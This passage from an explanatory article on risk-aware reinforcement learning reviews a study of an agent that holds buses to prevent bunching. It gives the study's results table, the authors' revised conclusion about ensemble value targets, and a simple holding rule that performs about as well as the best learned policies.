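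Because nobody knows the right level in advance, Zeng and Dixit let the robot try several policies and learn which one earns the most reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the highest-earning policy within about two minutes. But on grass it ruled out the 5 per cent policy, which had stayed upright most often but earned less reward per second. The selection rule is based only on return, so it can undo the caution learned in training, as Zeng and Dixit acknowledge. The robot also has to try the riskier policies to compare them, which is acceptable only if a fall would do no serious harm.

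### Keeping buses apart

On a bus line, failure is usually gradual. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, which delays it further, while the bus behind has fewer and catches up. Operators can prevent this bunching by briefly holding a bus at a stop.

In *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) train an agent to choose how long to hold each bus. Their simulated line has 22 stops, and buses leave each end every six minutes. Passenger arrivals and traffic speeds are random. The reward is higher when the gaps in front of and behind each bus are even and close to the schedule. It measures how regular the service is, so it is closer to a return than to a count of failures.

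The method extends SAC with an ensemble of value networks and two penalties. The first grows with disagreement between the networks and is meant to cover epistemic risk. The second is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of a network's weights and is meant to cover aleatoric risk, since a network with small weights reacts less to random changes in its input. But within any one update, the second penalty is the same for every state and action. It can make the network smoother, but it does not measure which traffic situations are noisier.

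The table gives rewards in thousands, where less negative is better. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs.

| Controller | End of training, three runs | Separate evaluation, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | −504 ± 30 | −482 ± 28 |
| Both penalties, 5 networks | −569 ± 217 | −557 ± 117 |
| Both penalties, 10 networks | −435 ± 16 | −446 ± 2 |
| Both penalties, 20 networks | −434 ± 42 | −441 ± 26 |
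| Weight penalty only | −519 ± 19 | −554 ± 34 |
| Disagreement penalty only | −926 ± 170 | −863 ± 130 |

With 10 or 20 networks, the full method did better than SAC, but with five it did worse on average and its results varied greatly between runs. The version with only the disagreement penalty collapsed. Zhang and Zheng first took this as evidence that the ensemble had treated random traffic as missing data, and that an agent must therefore handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

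Their revised paper withdraws that conclusion. In new controlled tests with 10 networks, they computed the learning target from either the lowest of the networks' estimates or their mean. The mean gave a better return and less biased values in all three runs. The minimum can be harmful because, if the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low, and repeated Bellman updates pass this error back to earlier states. In a separate controlled test, the weight penalty lowered the return in every run. These tests used a different implementation from the ablations in the table, so they do not fully explain the earlier collapse.

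A simple rule did about as well as the best learned policies. If $h_f$ is the time gap to the bus in front and $h_b$ the gap to the bus behind, both in seconds, the rule holds the bus for

$$\min\!\Big(60,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{h_b - h_f}{2}\Big)\Big) \text{ seconds}.$$

A bus 200 seconds behind the one in front and 300 seconds ahead of the next would wait for 50 seconds. In one simulated day, this rule scored −437,000, compared with −841,000 for never holding a bus. One day is too little evidence to rank the methods precisely, but the rule needs no training, ensemble or estimate of uncertainty. The policy with only the disagreement penalty did no better than never holding a bus.

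Holding also made the average passenger's trip about 1.1 minutes longer. The average wait at a stop fell from 3.76 to 3.62 minutes, but the average time on board rose from 10.93 to 12.19. The rule did make the service more regular, reducing the share of decisions at which a bus was within three minutes of a neighbour from 13.4 to 0.7 per cent.
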